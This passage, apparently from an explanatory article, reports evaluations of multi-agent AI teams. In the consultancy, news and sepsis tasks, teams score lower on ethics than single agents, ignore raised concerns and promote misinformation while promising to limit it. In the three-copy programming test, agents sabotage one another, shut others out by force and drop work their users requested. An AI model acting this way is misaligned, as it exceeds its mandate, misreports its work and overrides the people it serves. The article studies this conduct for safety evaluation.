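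The team's higher business score is harder to interpret, because judges of the consultancy's plans are told to penalise a proposal that moves to a "more generic or ethical problem" and to reward the most aggressive timetable. A single agent that proposes fairer loans to the bank therefore loses business points for the choice that earns it ethics points. Part of the team's advantage may come from being more willing to do what the client asked rather than from planning better.

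#### Why might teams behave worse?

Shen and colleagues identify two likely causes from the transcripts. First, dividing up a task can hide its ethical problem. An agent that only prepares financial projections may never consider who will pay the fees, whereas an agent working alone sees the whole request. Second, warnings don't affect the final result. Some consultancy agents raised concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them.

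In one news task, an agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher when they seemed more likely to be false. The team's recommendations were 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. This may have been a programming mistake that nobody caught, as happens when ordinary coding teams fail to check their work, rather than a decision to put views before accuracy.

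The transcripts suggest these causes but don't isolate them. One could give a single agent the same subtasks, starting each with an empty history, and combine its answers without discussion. If its ethics score fell as far as the team's did, dividing the work would be enough to explain the drop.

The gaps were smaller with Opus 4.5, which suggests that a newer model can avoid much of the problem, but the teams also lost nearly all of their business advantage on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams equally, so the gap stayed the same. Even on the consultancy tasks, a few Opus 4.5 teams produced plans with very low ethics scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Single GPT-4.1 agents already had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

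#### Testing the team itself

Evaluators can run their safety tests on the whole team, but the number of possible teams grows quickly. Testing four structures at three sizes on 12 tasks, 15 times each, would take 2,160 team runs for one model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that the teams' structure made little difference to the gap. If this holds elsewhere, it would be better to test a few structures and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks and newer models.

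### Copies with conflicting instructions

Some behaviour can't appear in a test of one agent. Anthropic gave three copies of a model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about one another at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work.

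The models differed in how the conflict ended. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model and counted a trial as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of trials. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or were unfinished when time ran out.

In some trials with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. An evaluator who recorded only the final state would miss the earlier harm, so the test also needs a record of what the agents did to one another during the trial.

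Agents can reach a truce without following their instructions. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned the work their users had asked for. A person might approve of that compromise or wish the agents had stopped to ask, so evaluators have to decide beforehand which outcomes count as good.

All the agents in a trial were copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same choices, so the results may not apply to groups of agents from different developers. Testing mixed groups would help, but 120 trials with three agents working for up to four hours already take as many as 1,440 agent-hours, and each new combination of models needs its own set of trials.
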